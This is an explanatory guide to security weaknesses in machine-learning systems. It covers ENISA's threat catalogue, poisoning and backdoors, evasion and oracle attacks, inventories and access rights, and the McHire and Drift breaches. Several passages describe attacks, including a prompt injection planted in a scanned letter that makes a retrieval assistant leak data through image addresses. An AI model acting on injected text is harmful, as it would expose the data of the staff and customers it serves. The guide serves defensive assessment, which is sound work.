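# Weaknesses that let attacks on machine-learning systems succeed, and how to find and fix them

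## What the weaknesses are and how they let attacks through

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples. Banks use it to score loan applications, hospitals to read scans, and mail providers to filter junk. Attackers can target these systems as they would any other software, with a stolen password or a bug in the code. Learning from examples also creates weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. Attackers can tamper with the examples, work out from the program's answers what the examples contained, or craft an input that the program gets wrong.

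In security, a threat is something that could go wrong through an attacker's act, an error or a failure. A weakness, or vulnerability, is a property of the system or the organisation running it that lets the threat succeed. A control is a measure that removes the weakness or limits the harm that can result from it.

A company might retrain its spam filter every night on the messages its staff marked as "spam" or "not spam" that day. The threat is a spammer who gets hold of a few staff accounts and marks his own advertisements as "not spam" every night until the filter lets them through. The weakness is that the training uses every mark without checking it. The engineers can add two controls by holding back marks from accounts with unusual activity and testing each new version of the filter on a fixed set of known spam before they switch it on. The spammer will still want to get his advertisements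 through, and an organisation can rarely change that, so assessors spend most of their time on weaknesses.

Attacks of this kind are common against spam filters and network intrusion detectors that keep learning while in use, according to *SoK*, a survey of research on the security and privacy of machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016).

### From data collection to monitoring

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides the life of a model into ten stages. The spam filter passes through all of them. The engineers collect the old mail (data collection), throw out duplicates and damaged messages (data cleaning), and turn each message into numbers, such as counts of certain words (preprocessing). They choose a type of model (design) and train it (training). They test it, adjust its settings (optimisation)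 and evaluate the result before they put it into service (deployment). From then on they watch how it performs (monitoring).

Training is the stage that sets this apart from other software. In the notation of Papernot and colleagues a model is a function $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, here the message in its numerical form, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Given $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the training procedure looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average error small:

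$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label. In a filter that does not keep learning, $\theta$ stays fixed after training, and the model computes $h_\theta(x)$ for new messages. Engineers test the model by counting its correct answers on a test set that they kept out of training.

The test result indicates how well the filter will handle next month's mail only if that mail resembles the mail in the training and test sets, or, formally, comes from the same probability distribution. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who breaks this assumption, either by changing the training data or by changing what reaches the model afterwards. The test also measures an average, so a filter could be right about 99.9% of messages and wrong about nearly every message of some rare kind,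 with little effect on its score. Attackers look for messages of this kind, which ordinary senders have no reason to write.

Poisoning means altering the training data, or the model itself, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The spammer who falsely marks messages is doing this. A subtler version plants a backdoor, which is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, the filter might work normally except that it lets through any message containing a certain odd phrase, so a test without that phrase won't reveal the backdoor.

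In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. A spammer, for instance, misspells telltale words or pads an advertisement with harmless sentences until the filter misclassifies it. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and with images the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. ENISA gives the case of someone projecting a picture onto a house, which makes a self-driving car brake suddenly. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change will do the most damage, while in a "black-box" attack he lacks them and has to probe the model from outside.

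Probing a model is itself an attack, known as an oracle attack. The attacker sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs to learn about the model or its training data. Our spammer might rent a mailbox behind the same filter and see which of his drafts arrive. A more patient attacker could attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a given record, such as a confidential letter, was in the training data. He could also attempt model extraction, which means copying the model's parameters or behaviour.

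ENISA marks which of its ten stages each threat can occur at. Evasion and oracle attacks appear only at the last stage, monitoring, which has to cover the model's whole working life because the scheme has no separate stage for use. Poisoning appears at eight stages, all except testing and evaluation. Data leaks and compromises of software libraries can happen at any stage. An assessor who examines only the finished model therefore starts after most of the stages at which poisoning can occur.

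### How ENISA built its catalogue

The stages come from a larger study that ENISA published in December 2021. It took the threats from ENISA's earlier *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) and added the weaknesses behind them and the controls against them. ENISA's staff collected more than 200 documents on machine learning, about a hundred of them on security, and classified 40 common algorithms. They then identified threats and weaknesses, and finally controls, which they took partly from the research literature and partly from the information security standards ISO 27001 and 27002 and the American NIST 800-53 catalogue. At each step they consulted a working group of outside experts. The group included academics, people from industry, and staff from Europol, the European Defence Agency and the telecommunications standards body ETSI, according to ENISA's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*.

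ENISA based the catalogue on reading and expert judgement, without running experiments or counting incidents. Its links between weaknesses and threats are therefore good evidence that the connections make sense, but they don't show how often anyone exploits the weaknesses.

The catalogue has six main threats, including evasion, oracle attacks and poisoning. Model or data disclosure covers leaks by any route, including a careless supplier or an employee's mistake. ENISA acknowledges that oracle attacks could count as a special case of disclosure, but lists them separately to cover both properly. Compromise of components means that an attacker compromises something the developers used to build the system, such as an open-source library. Failure or malfunction covers a system that stops working or is unavailable, but not a model that is too inaccurate for its job.

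Under these stand seven sub-threats:

- adversarial examples that the attacker crafts with inside knowledge of the model;
- false labels on training data;
- disclosure of data;
- disclosure of the model's internals;
- human error;
- denial of service, through malformed input or through a "sponge example", an input that keeps the model computing for an unusually long time;
- security incidents that a project team does not report to the people who handle incidents.

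ENISA lists 37 controls to address these weaknesses. Eleven are organisational, such as adding the system to the organisation's inventory of assets. Ten are ordinary technical controls, such as protecting the test environment. The remaining sixteen are specific to machine learning, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data. More than half of the controls would therefore apply equally to other software, such as a payroll system. ENISA included these general controls deliberately, because it considers that measures specific to machine learning give only a partial picture of the security work.

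### Six weaknesses and the threats behind them

The 2021 mapping has about sixty entries for weaknesses, many of them repeated under different threats. ENISA's *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (2023) gives six of them as examples. The table lists these six with the threats and controls that ENISA attached to them in 2021, and shows how each might look in the spam filter.

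| Weakness | Threats | Control | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on adversarial examples | Evasion | Add adversarial examples to the training data | Misspelt or padded spam gets through |
| Private information that outsiders can retrieve from the model | Oracle attacks; data disclosure | Differential privacy; against data disclosure, also less information in the outputs | The filter's scores show that a certain letter was in the training mail |
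| Too little data to withstand poisoning | Poisoning | Enlarge the training dataset | A few dozen false marks outweigh the honest ones |
| Poor management of access rights | Oracle attacks; poisoning; model or data disclosure; compromise of components; human error | Access rights by role, with least privilege | Any employee can overwrite the labels |
| Vulnerable components, anywhere in the supply chain | Compromise of components | Check the components for vulnerabilities | A tampered library copies the mail it processes |
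| System missing from the cyber-resilience strategy | Failure or malfunction | Include the system in that strategy | The filter breaks and nobody kept a clean earlier version |

In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples against their own model, label them correctly and train the model on them. For the spam filter, they would write the misspelt advertisements themselves and label them spam. This adds some of the rare, peculiar messages to the training data, so training penalizes the model's errors on them.

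A model often answers with more confidence about records it was trained on than about similar ones it was not, and an outsider can use the difference to guess whether a record was in the training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model reveals. When the limit is tight, the outsider has little difference to observe.

Enlarging the dataset dilutes any false labels in it. Fifty false labels make up 5% of a thousand examples but only 0.05% of a hundred thousand. ENISA adds that this helps more against attacks on the model's general performance than against backdoors, and that the extra data must come from a reliable source.

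Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its task needs. ENISA applies it to end users as well as staff, so someone who may submit inputs to the model should have no access to its configuration. Of the six weaknesses, poor access management appears most often in the mapping, in five places, so fixing it helps against several threats at once. The entries for evasion leave it out, which is reasonable because the spammer needs no rights inside the company to send it a message. Tight permissions may stop him from getting the model's parameters, but he can still probe the model.

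A component is any library, model file, dataset, tool or service that the developers use to build the system. They may use dozens of components that others wrote, and a flaw in one becomes a flaw in the product. The cyber-resilience strategy is the organisation's set of plans for getting through a cyber incident and recovering from it. Leaving the filter out of those plans makes the damage from an attack or an accidental failure last longer, although it does not help an attacker break in.

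### Two meanings of "retrieved information"

One of the six has caused confusion because ENISA changed its wording. In 2021 ENISA called the weakness "The model allows private information to be retrieved", meaning that an outsider can retrieve information the model holds from training. The corresponding item in the 2023 list is "poor control over which information is retrieved by the model", which sounds as if the model does the retrieving. The context in 2023 does little to correct this impression, since ENISA names only five of its six threats there and leaves out oracle attacks, one of the two threats under which it had filed this weakness. However, ENISA refers readers to the 2021 report for details, so it very probably meant the same weakness.

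The new wording happens to fit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that has since become common. When a user asks a question, a RAG system fetches relevant documents and gives them, along with the question, to a language model, which produces text. A company's staff assistant might, for example, fetch pages of the staff handbook to answer a question about parental leave. Such systems usually store each passage as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. According to SC Media's trade-press article *LLM vector flaws threaten data security, privacy, and model integrity*, researchers warn that flaws in this part of a system could let attackers insert malicious content or reach sensitive information.

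The two readings of "poor control of retrieved information" call for different repairs. Suppose the assistant tells an employee a colleague's salary. If the model reproduced the figure from its training data, the problem is what the model retained, and differential privacy during training would have been a relevant control. If the system fetched the colleague's contract from a shared folder, differential privacy would not have helped, because the contract was not in the training data. The system should instead have checked whether the employee was allowed to read that file. Anyone who finds the phrase on an assessment form should ask which reading its author meant.

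RAG also creates a risk that a fetched document may contain a sentence addressed to the model, and that the model may act on it. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in a web page or file that the system later fetches.

### Where the catalogue stops

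The 2021 catalogue is too early to have an entry for prompt injection. Its 40 algorithms include GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, but ENISA grouped it with classification algorithms, such as those that decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. That was defensible given the threats of the time, but it does not describe an agent, a language model that can use tools to do things such as read mail, run code or change records.

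If the company replaces the spam filter with an agent that reads incoming mail, answers routine questions and forwards invoices, a hostile message can do more than land in the wrong folder. It may contain an instruction, and if the agent follows it, the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. Access rights now concern what the model can reach as well as which people can reach the model. An assessor needs a later source for the newer attacks. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, keeps evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for models that predict. According to the OECD's summary, it adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents for models that generate content.

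ENISA also left out threats to infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and cloud accounts on which a model runs. The omission matters because most of the attacks identified in a survey that ENISA cited in 2023 involved infrastructure. The survey, by Grosse and colleagues, covered 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Evasion came to 2.1% and poisoning to 1.4%, or three people and two if these are shares of the 139. The true figures may well be higher, since respondents can report only the attacks they noticed and a successful evasion is hard to notice. The survey also dates from 2022. Even so, an organisation that works through all the machine-learning entries but neglects its cloud passwords probably has its priorities wrong. The 2023 framework partly fills the gap by starting with the infrastructure and treating the machine-learning system as a layer on top.

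Finally, ENISA itself describes the controls specific to machine learning as "not validated in depth", with no standard for applying them and no common benchmark for comparing them. An attacker who knows which control is in place may find a way around it. Some controls also reduce accuracy, and ENISA warns that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance. A tick beside "adversarial training" on an assessment form therefore shows only that somebody carried out the procedure. Someone still has to measure, on the system at hand, how many altered messages get past the filter.

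## Listing the system's parts and the weaknesses that apply

Assessors can test only the parts of a system they know about, so an assessment begins with an inventory. For example, a hypothetical insurer runs two machine-learning systems.

The first is a fraud classifier, which scores each incoming claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The insurer pays low-scoring claims automatically and sends high-scoring ones to investigators. Sixty claims handlers label closed claims as "fraud" or "honest", and every month the insurer retrains the classifier on those labels. Brokers, who file claims for their clients, can enter a draft in a web portal and see its score, so they can attach more evidence to a doubtful claim.

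The second is an assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents using retrieval-augmented generation. A supplier owns the language model and runs it on its own servers. The assistant can search the documents and write an answer, but it cannot send mail or change records.

### Drawing up the inventory

The assessor first draws a diagram of how data, instructions and actions move through each system, as the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends. OWASP is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, and the AI Exchange is its general guide to AI. The assessor then lists the data stores, models, code, accounts, tools and suppliers involved at each step. The classifier's diagram runs from the claim form through the claims database, the labelling screen, the monthly training job and the model file to the brokers' portal. The assistant's diagram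 runs from the shared folders through a search index and the supplier's model to a chat window.

Some entries are easy to overlook because they don't look like software. One is the assistant's system prompt, a standing set of instructions that goes to the model with every question. Anyone who can edit it can change how the assistant behaves. Datasets belong on the list too. In its guidance on assessing machine-learning security, Microsoft treats each subset of a dataset as a separate dataset and asks organisations to trace every model back to the data used to train it. If a model in use turns out to come from untracked data, Microsoft advises withdrawing it until someone has matched it to a known dataset. For example, if the insurer discovers that a handler entered false labels in March, it can tell which versions of the classifier to distrust only if it recorded which claims went into each.

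The inventory also needs to record the connections between parts. The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires this. At the insurer, the search index copies new files from the claims folder every night. Someone who looked at the folder and the index separately would miss that a bad document added to the folder will be in the index by morning.

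Each part then needs an owner, meaning a named person, not a department such as "IT", who can answer questions about it and approve changes to it. If a supplier runs the part, the inventory should name both the supplier and the employee who manages the contract. The OWASP AI Exchange advises recording responsibility for each component separately, because one product can combine a rented model, a downloaded one and one that the organisation trained itself. The insurer is responsible for all of its classifier except the libraries it downloads. It is also responsible for the assistant's documents, system prompt, accounts and chat window, but not for how the supplier trained the model.

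Finally, the assessor records who can read, write or query each part. Querying a model means sending it an input and seeing at least some of the output. The permission settings are a good place to start, but they list only people and programs with accounts. A repair shop with no account at the insurer can still write to the assistant's sources, because a clerk scans its letters about damaged cars into the claims folder and the index picks them up that night. Claimants likewise write most of the classifier's training data, although they don't choose the labels.

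The language model should appear in the access column too. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential attacker, because anyone who controls the model's input may be able to use anything the model can reach. If the assistant's account can open the personnel folder, the assessor should write "assistant" beside that folder, just as they would list a person who can read it.

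### From positions to weaknesses

After completing the access column, the assessor can ask what an attacker in each position could plausibly do and what the motive would be.

A claimant files perhaps one claim a year and learns only whether the insurer paid. He can word the claim to look harmless, which is a simple form of evasion, but he has little chance to study the model. A dishonest broker can study it far more easily, because he can enter a draft, see its score, change a detail and check the new score, as often as the portal allows. He might also use the scores for membership inference.

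A claims handler can write the labels used to train a classifier. If sixty handlers share the work evenly, each supplies under 2% of the labels. But a handler who deals with every claim from one repair shop supplies all the labels for that shop, and the classifier may learn to treat that shop's claims as legitimate. Assessors should therefore ask what share of the labels a person controls within each kind of claim, as well as overall.

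This exercise produces a long list, and much of it will not matter. The OWASP AI Exchange offers a decision tree for shortening it, with questions about who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds documents to the model's input, whether the model classifies things and whether it can trigger actions. The answers show which threats are possible. The assessor then considers motive and harm. The Exchange gives the example of a patient who submits a photograph of his skin for diagnosis. He could perhaps fool the model with paint, but he normally has no reason to want a wrong diagnosis, unless he is claiming compensation for the disease.

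Membership inference against the insurer's classifier stays on the list. The Exchange considers it a concern only where the mere presence of a record in the training data is sensitive, and the insurer's training data includes injury claims. Copying the classifier also stays on the list, even if no competitor would want a copy, because a fraudster could use one to test false claims without the insurer noticing.

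Whether prompt injection through the repair shop's letter applies is harder to decide. To steal data this way, an attacker needs to get his text to the model, the model needs access to something sensitive, and there has to be a way to send the data out. The Exchange regards the leak as theoretical if there is no way out. The weakness stays on the list even though the assistant can't send mail, because the chat window displays images from outside addresses. An attacker could trick the model into writing an image address that contains the data, and the employee's browser would pass the data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. The inventory therefore lists the chat window as a separate part.

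| Part | Owner | Who can read, write or query it | Weaknesses to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: labelled claims | Head of claims | Data team reads; handlers write labels; claimants and brokers write the claims | Nobody checks the labels; some kinds of fraud have few examples |
| Classifier: model file | Lead data scientist | Data team and the training job's account read and write | Too many people can overwrite it; the recovery plan omits it |
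| Classifier: score in the portal | Portal manager | Brokers and handlers query | No training on adversarial examples; detailed scores may reveal training records or help someone copy the model |
| Classifier: training library | Lead data scientist | Outside programmers write; data team installs | Nobody checks it for known flaws |
| Assistant: folders and index | Knowledge manager | Staff read through the assistant; staff and outside correspondents write | Answers ignore who may open a file; outsiders' text reaches the model |
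| Assistant: system prompt | Lead developer | Two developers write | No record of changes |
| Assistant: supplier's model | IT contracts manager | Staff query; supplier can read the questions | Nobody knows what the supplier stores |
| Assistant: chat window | Intranet manager | Staff read | It displays images from outside addresses |

The insurer can then score and rank these entries. It should also keep the rejected ones and briefly note why each was rejected, since the reason may stop being true.

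### Which catalogue to use

An assessor who relies only on imagination will miss weaknesses, so it makes sense to check the list against a published catalogue, though no single catalogue suits every purpose.

| Catalogue | Best used for | Coverage | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's 2021 study | Linking weaknesses to threats and controls | Machine learning before the spread of assistants and agents | December 2021 |
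| NIST AI 100-2 | Naming and defining attacks | Models that predict and models that generate content | 2025 edition |
| MITRE ATLAS | Working out an attacker's steps | Attack techniques, mitigations and case studies | Monthly releases |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Selecting the threats and controls for one system | All kinds of AI, including privacy | Continuous updates |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Briefing people quickly | Ten risks of applications built on language models | August 2026 |
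| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Briefing people on agents | Ten risks of systems that act on their own | December 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Judging whether an organisation did the work | Thirteen principles, from design to disposal | V2.1.1, December 2025 |

The OWASP AI Exchange is the best place for the insurer to start, because its decision tree begins from the system at hand and it covers both classifiers and language models. However, it is more than 300 pages long, up from "over 200 pages" in a 2025 copy, and its editors change it continuously. An assessor should save a dated copy, because a colleague who checks the work next year may find different text at the same address.

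ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, is more useful for working out what someone could do from a given position. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. One tactic concerns access to the model, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that the techniques available to an attacker depend on that access. The insurer's brokers have black-box access and its data team has white-box access.

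ATLAS also changes fast. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques in the September 2025 release, while CyberDefenders, a training company, counts roughly 101 in the May 2026 release. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) attributes part of the growth to new material on agents and language models, and reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month. A claim that a system was checked against ATLAS therefore means little without the release number. Since September 2025, MITRE has also labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, which is a weaker reason for concern than a record of real attacks.

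OWASP's two top-ten lists are short enough to present at a board meeting. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) page dates the language-model list to 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more power to act than it should have. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) tested its experts' views for this edition against thousands of real incidents, so the ranking now rests on more than opinion. However, it is an average over other organisations' systems, so it may not fit the insurer's assistant. The assistant cannot change anything, so excessive agency hardly concerns it at present, while "vector and embedding weaknesses", which the article names ninth, directly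 concern its search index. The AI Exchange also warns that the list is deliberately incomplete, so nobody should use it as a checklist.

The list for agents came out separately. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says the list's first edition came out on 9 December, although the list is dated 2026. CyberSaint describes the two lists as meant to be used together. A company whose model can take actions should consult both.

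Unlike the rest, ETSI's standard sets out what organisations have to do and contains little on how attacks work, so it suits an auditor better than someone hunting for weaknesses. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Keeping an inventory is a requirement, while logging changes to system prompts is a recommendation. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and turned it into a European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. An auditor who wants more technical detail can use OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of strictness.

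ETSI's catalogue is recent but still lists the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy among its references, so anyone who follows that reference should read the 2025 edition instead.

### Parts that go missing

Inventories are most likely to miss AI tools that nobody registered. An insurance claims handler, for example, may well paste a twelve-page medical report into a free chatbot on his phone and ask for a summary. A company the insurer has no contract with then holds sensitive data, and none of the insurer's system diagrams show this. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* suggests surveying staff about the AI they use and plan to use, and treats the resulting inventory as the minimum starting point. Staff may not admit everything in a survey, so the assessor should compare their answers with purchase records and with logs of the outside services that office computers contact. Banning these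 tools may just make staff less open about using them. The AI Exchange considers a good approved alternative the best remedy, along with a clear explanation of the risks.

Test copies are also often missing from the list. Suppose a data scientist copied 40,000 claims and a version of the classifier to a test server two years ago and has since left. The claims are still confidential, but they are probably less well protected than in the main database. A fraudster could also test false claims on the old model, since those that fool it may fool its successor. ETSI requires organisations to keep non-public training data within their training and development environments, and Microsoft suggests a medium severity rating for a model outside production that holds information about production models. The assessor should ask each team what copies it has and also search the storage accounts, because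 people forget what they copied.

The inventory should include models rented from suppliers, which organisations sometimes leave out because they regard them as the supplier's problem. Some weaknesses are the supplier's to fix, since the insurer cannot inspect or clean the training data of a rented language model. But if the assistant shows a clerk a file that she may not open, the fault lies in the insurer's own index, however well the supplier protects its servers. For the parts the customer cannot control, the OWASP AI Exchange tells it to turn each missing control into a requirement on the supplier and then check the evidence. The inventory should at least record where the model runs, what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether it trains on customers' questions. The supplier's answers need careful reading, because a "private instance", for example, may mean a private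 connection to a model shared with other customers.

An inventory that was once complete can also be wrong a few months later. ETSI requires organisations to revisit their threat analysis whenever they add or change a setting, and the AI Exchange recommends new tests after any change to a model, prompt, document source or tool. Suppose the insurer's managers ask the developers to let the assistant send mail to customers, a change that might take an afternoon. An attacker using a hostile letter would then have a second way to get data out of the company, and excessive agency, which hardly concerned the insurer before, would belong near the top of its list.

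## Access rights to data, models and tools

The insurer's inventory lists which people and programs can read, write or query each part of its two systems. Some need their access, and others still have it only because nobody removed it. Attackers can use either kind of access by bribing the person, stealing the login or tricking the program.

### What each right makes possible

Write access to the labels lets an attacker poison the training data. For instance, a handler who labels every claim from one repair shop could enter false labels. Write access to the model file is more dangerous because the attacker can replace the classifier immediately, without having to outweigh the other handlers' honest labels.

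Read access to the model file permits theft, since the parameters are just numbers in a file. It also permits white-box evasion, because someone who has the parameters $\theta$ can compute the gradient

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(h_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

which gives, for each detail of a claim $x$, how fast the classifier's error grows as that detail changes. A fraudster would alter the details with the largest values first.

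The right to query is enough for an oracle attack, so the portal should limit how many drafts a broker can score. But one right can give someone others. Anyone who copies the model file can query the copy on their own computer as often as they like, bypassing the portal's limit. Anyone who can read the training claims doesn't need membership inference. Anyone who can edit the training script has, in effect, all the rights of the training job that runs it, including the right to write new models. Assessors should therefore look for people who control a program with broad rights, even if their own accounts look harmless.

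ENISA lists "weak access protection mechanisms" as a separate weakness from poor management of access rights. Even if the insurer assigned every access right correctly, an attacker could still gain those rights by guessing a password.

### A table of roles

In role-based access control, administrators attach rights to roles, such as "claims handler", and then assign people to the roles. If the insurer decides that handlers should no longer see exact scores, it changes one role instead of sixty accounts. A handler who moves to marketing loses the old role and its rights. Programs and outside users, such as brokers, need roles too.

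To apply least privilege, the insurer should start from what each role does in an ordinary month. People tend to ask for access they might want one day, so past logs are a better guide than a survey. The result might look like this, with a dash for no access:

| Role | Labels | Training claims | New model version | Model in use | Portal score | Assistant's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
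| Claims handler | Write, own cases | – | – | – | Read, own cases | Read, permitted files |
| Data scientist | Read | Read | Read and test | – | – | Read, permitted files |
| Training job | Read | Read | Write | – | – | – |
| Release manager | – | – | Read and test | Replace | – | Read, permitted files |
| Scoring service | – | – | – | Read | Write | – |
| Broker | – | File clients' claims | – | – | Query, own drafts, limited number | – |

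Before this change, everyone on the data team could overwrite the classifier. Now only the release manager can replace the version in use. As a result, a data scientist who finds the classifier broken on a Sunday night cannot repair it alone. For such cases, the insurer needs an emergency account that two people must open together and that alerts the security team whenever someone uses it.

"Own cases" takes more work than the other entries. A role identifies someone as a handler, but the claims system also has to check, for each claim, whether that handler is responsible for it. Developers sometimes build the role check and forget the check on each claim.

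### Separating labelling, training and release

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In the table, handlers label the data, the training job trains the model, and the release manager installs it. A data scientist can still change the training script, but a colleague should have to review the change first. The data scientist can't edit a model on a laptop and pass it on, because only the training job can write new versions.

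This separation of roles makes secret changes harder, but it does not make a bad model easier to detect. If a data scientist and his reviewer both miss a backdoor in a downloaded dataset, the release manager will probably miss it too. The separation does guarantee a record of which data and script produced the model, and who approved them.

The rule has to apply to people as well as roles. On a data team of three, someone will cover for the release manager during leave and hold two roles at once. The release system can enforce the rule by blocking a release from anyone who changed that version of the script or its labels.

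### The McHire login

In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment site that most McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The researchers report in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) that they tried prompt injection on the bot and failed. They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both user name and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

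That account should have shown them only the test restaurant's applicants, but the site fetched each applicant's chat by its number without checking whether the account was allowed to see it. The researchers' own test application had a number slightly above 64 million. When they requested a lower one, they received a stranger's name and contact details, and a token for logging in as that person.

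The missing check was arguably a worse failure than the password, though the password got most of the attention. According to Carroll and Curry, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the missing check, which would include restaurant managers with strong passwords.

The researchers said the data of more than 64 million applicants was exposed. Paradox replies in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were chats, not job applications, and that most contained no personal data. It says the researchers downloaded seven records, five of them with personal details, and that no other outsider had used the test account. Both claims can be true if 64 million is the number of records that outsiders could have accessed, not the number of people whose data was taken.

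Paradox disabled the login and added the missing protection within hours. It also promised to set up a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and to provide a contact address for its security team, which the researchers had looked for but couldn't find.

### Old accounts and test systems

Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019. Paradox had tightened its password rules since then but never applied them to this account, and the testers it hired to try to break in (penetration testing) missed the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) reports in *Poor Passwords Tattle on AI Hiring Bot Maker Paradox.ai* that the company had passed two demanding security audits in 2019. Paradox said it did not hold contractors to its internal standards at that time.

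An audit certificate is therefore weak evidence that access rights are in order. A list of all accounts sorted by date of last login is better evidence, and an administrator can usually produce one in an afternoon. If Paradox had automatically disabled accounts after 90 days without use, this account would have stopped working more than five years before the researchers found it.

The same list helps with people who have left. ENISA wants every user of a machine-learning system to go through the organisation's departure process. Closing the personal account of the insurer's former data scientist would not have been enough, because he also left behind a test server and may have created program passwords that still work. On his last day, his manager should have assigned each of these to a new owner or deleted it.

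ENISA asks for test environments to be protected as well as the live system unless the sensitive information has been removed. Deleting names from injury claims may not be enough, because "fell from the church roof in May" identifies a person in a small town. The insurer could test whether the portal works with invented claims, but it needs real ones to measure the classifier's accuracy. The data team should keep those in a single, well-protected test environment used only for that purpose. Test accounts inside a live system, like the one at McHire, should at least have an expiry date.

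A second factor, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key, would very likely have stopped anyone who merely guessed "123456". It gives less protection against malware on an employee's computer. Krebs on Security found that a password-stealing program had infected a Paradox developer's device in June 2025 and taken hundreds of passwords, along with login cookies. Browsers send these cookies so that users need not log in again, and a thief who has a valid one can sometimes skip both the password and the second factor. One of the developer's cookies, for the company's central login, was set to expire in December. Paradox said that few of the passwords still worked, and a server can reject a cookie before it expires, but an employer should not have to rely on that for half a year. Sessions that end after a working day would leave the thief much less time.

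### Tokens and the Drift theft

Programs can't type a code from a phone, so they usually identify themselves with a token, a string of characters that works like a password and grants a particular set of rights. OAuth, a common standard for issuing tokens, lets a company give one supplier's program access to the company's account with another supplier.

Many businesses had connected Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account when CyberScoop, a security news site, reported on the company's findings.

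*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, including support cases and lists of users. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine and Drift had permission to read those records.

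Larsen, who works at Google, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The first figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and the second leaves out any that had not yet checked or chose not to disclose that they were affected.

Access rights were a problem in two places. One person's access to a code account led, by steps that Salesloft has only partly described, to the keys of hundreds of customers. Those customers had also let a sales chatbot read far more than it probably needed. A program that books sales meetings may need names and appointments, but it's hard to see why it would need thousands of support cases. A customer who had withheld the cases would have lost less, even with the same breach at Salesloft.

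On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. That stopped further exports, but the passwords and keys in the stolen records stayed valid until each customer changed them. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft. Google issued a public warning six days later. On 28 August it added that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Salesloft has since replaced its credentials, strengthened the login for privileged users, shortened internal sessions, improved its logging and cut privileges to the minimum each function needs.

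Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. Suppose the insurer's training job uses a password stored in its script and valid all year. The insurer could instead issue a six-hour token at the start of each monthly run. The job would then have working credentials for 72 of the year's 8,760 hours, or less than 1% of the time. The benefit disappears if the thief also gets a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to obtain new tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel both kinds. The insurer should keep refresh tokens in a separate, better-guarded store and accept its training token only from the training server's network address.

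### Reading the logs

The Drift attacker deleted the jobs that had run his queries, but the logs survived, so customers could still find out what he had read. The insurer should likewise store its logs where the people they track can't alter them. The logs need to record every changed label, every replaced model, every export of training claims and every query in the portal, each with the account and the time.

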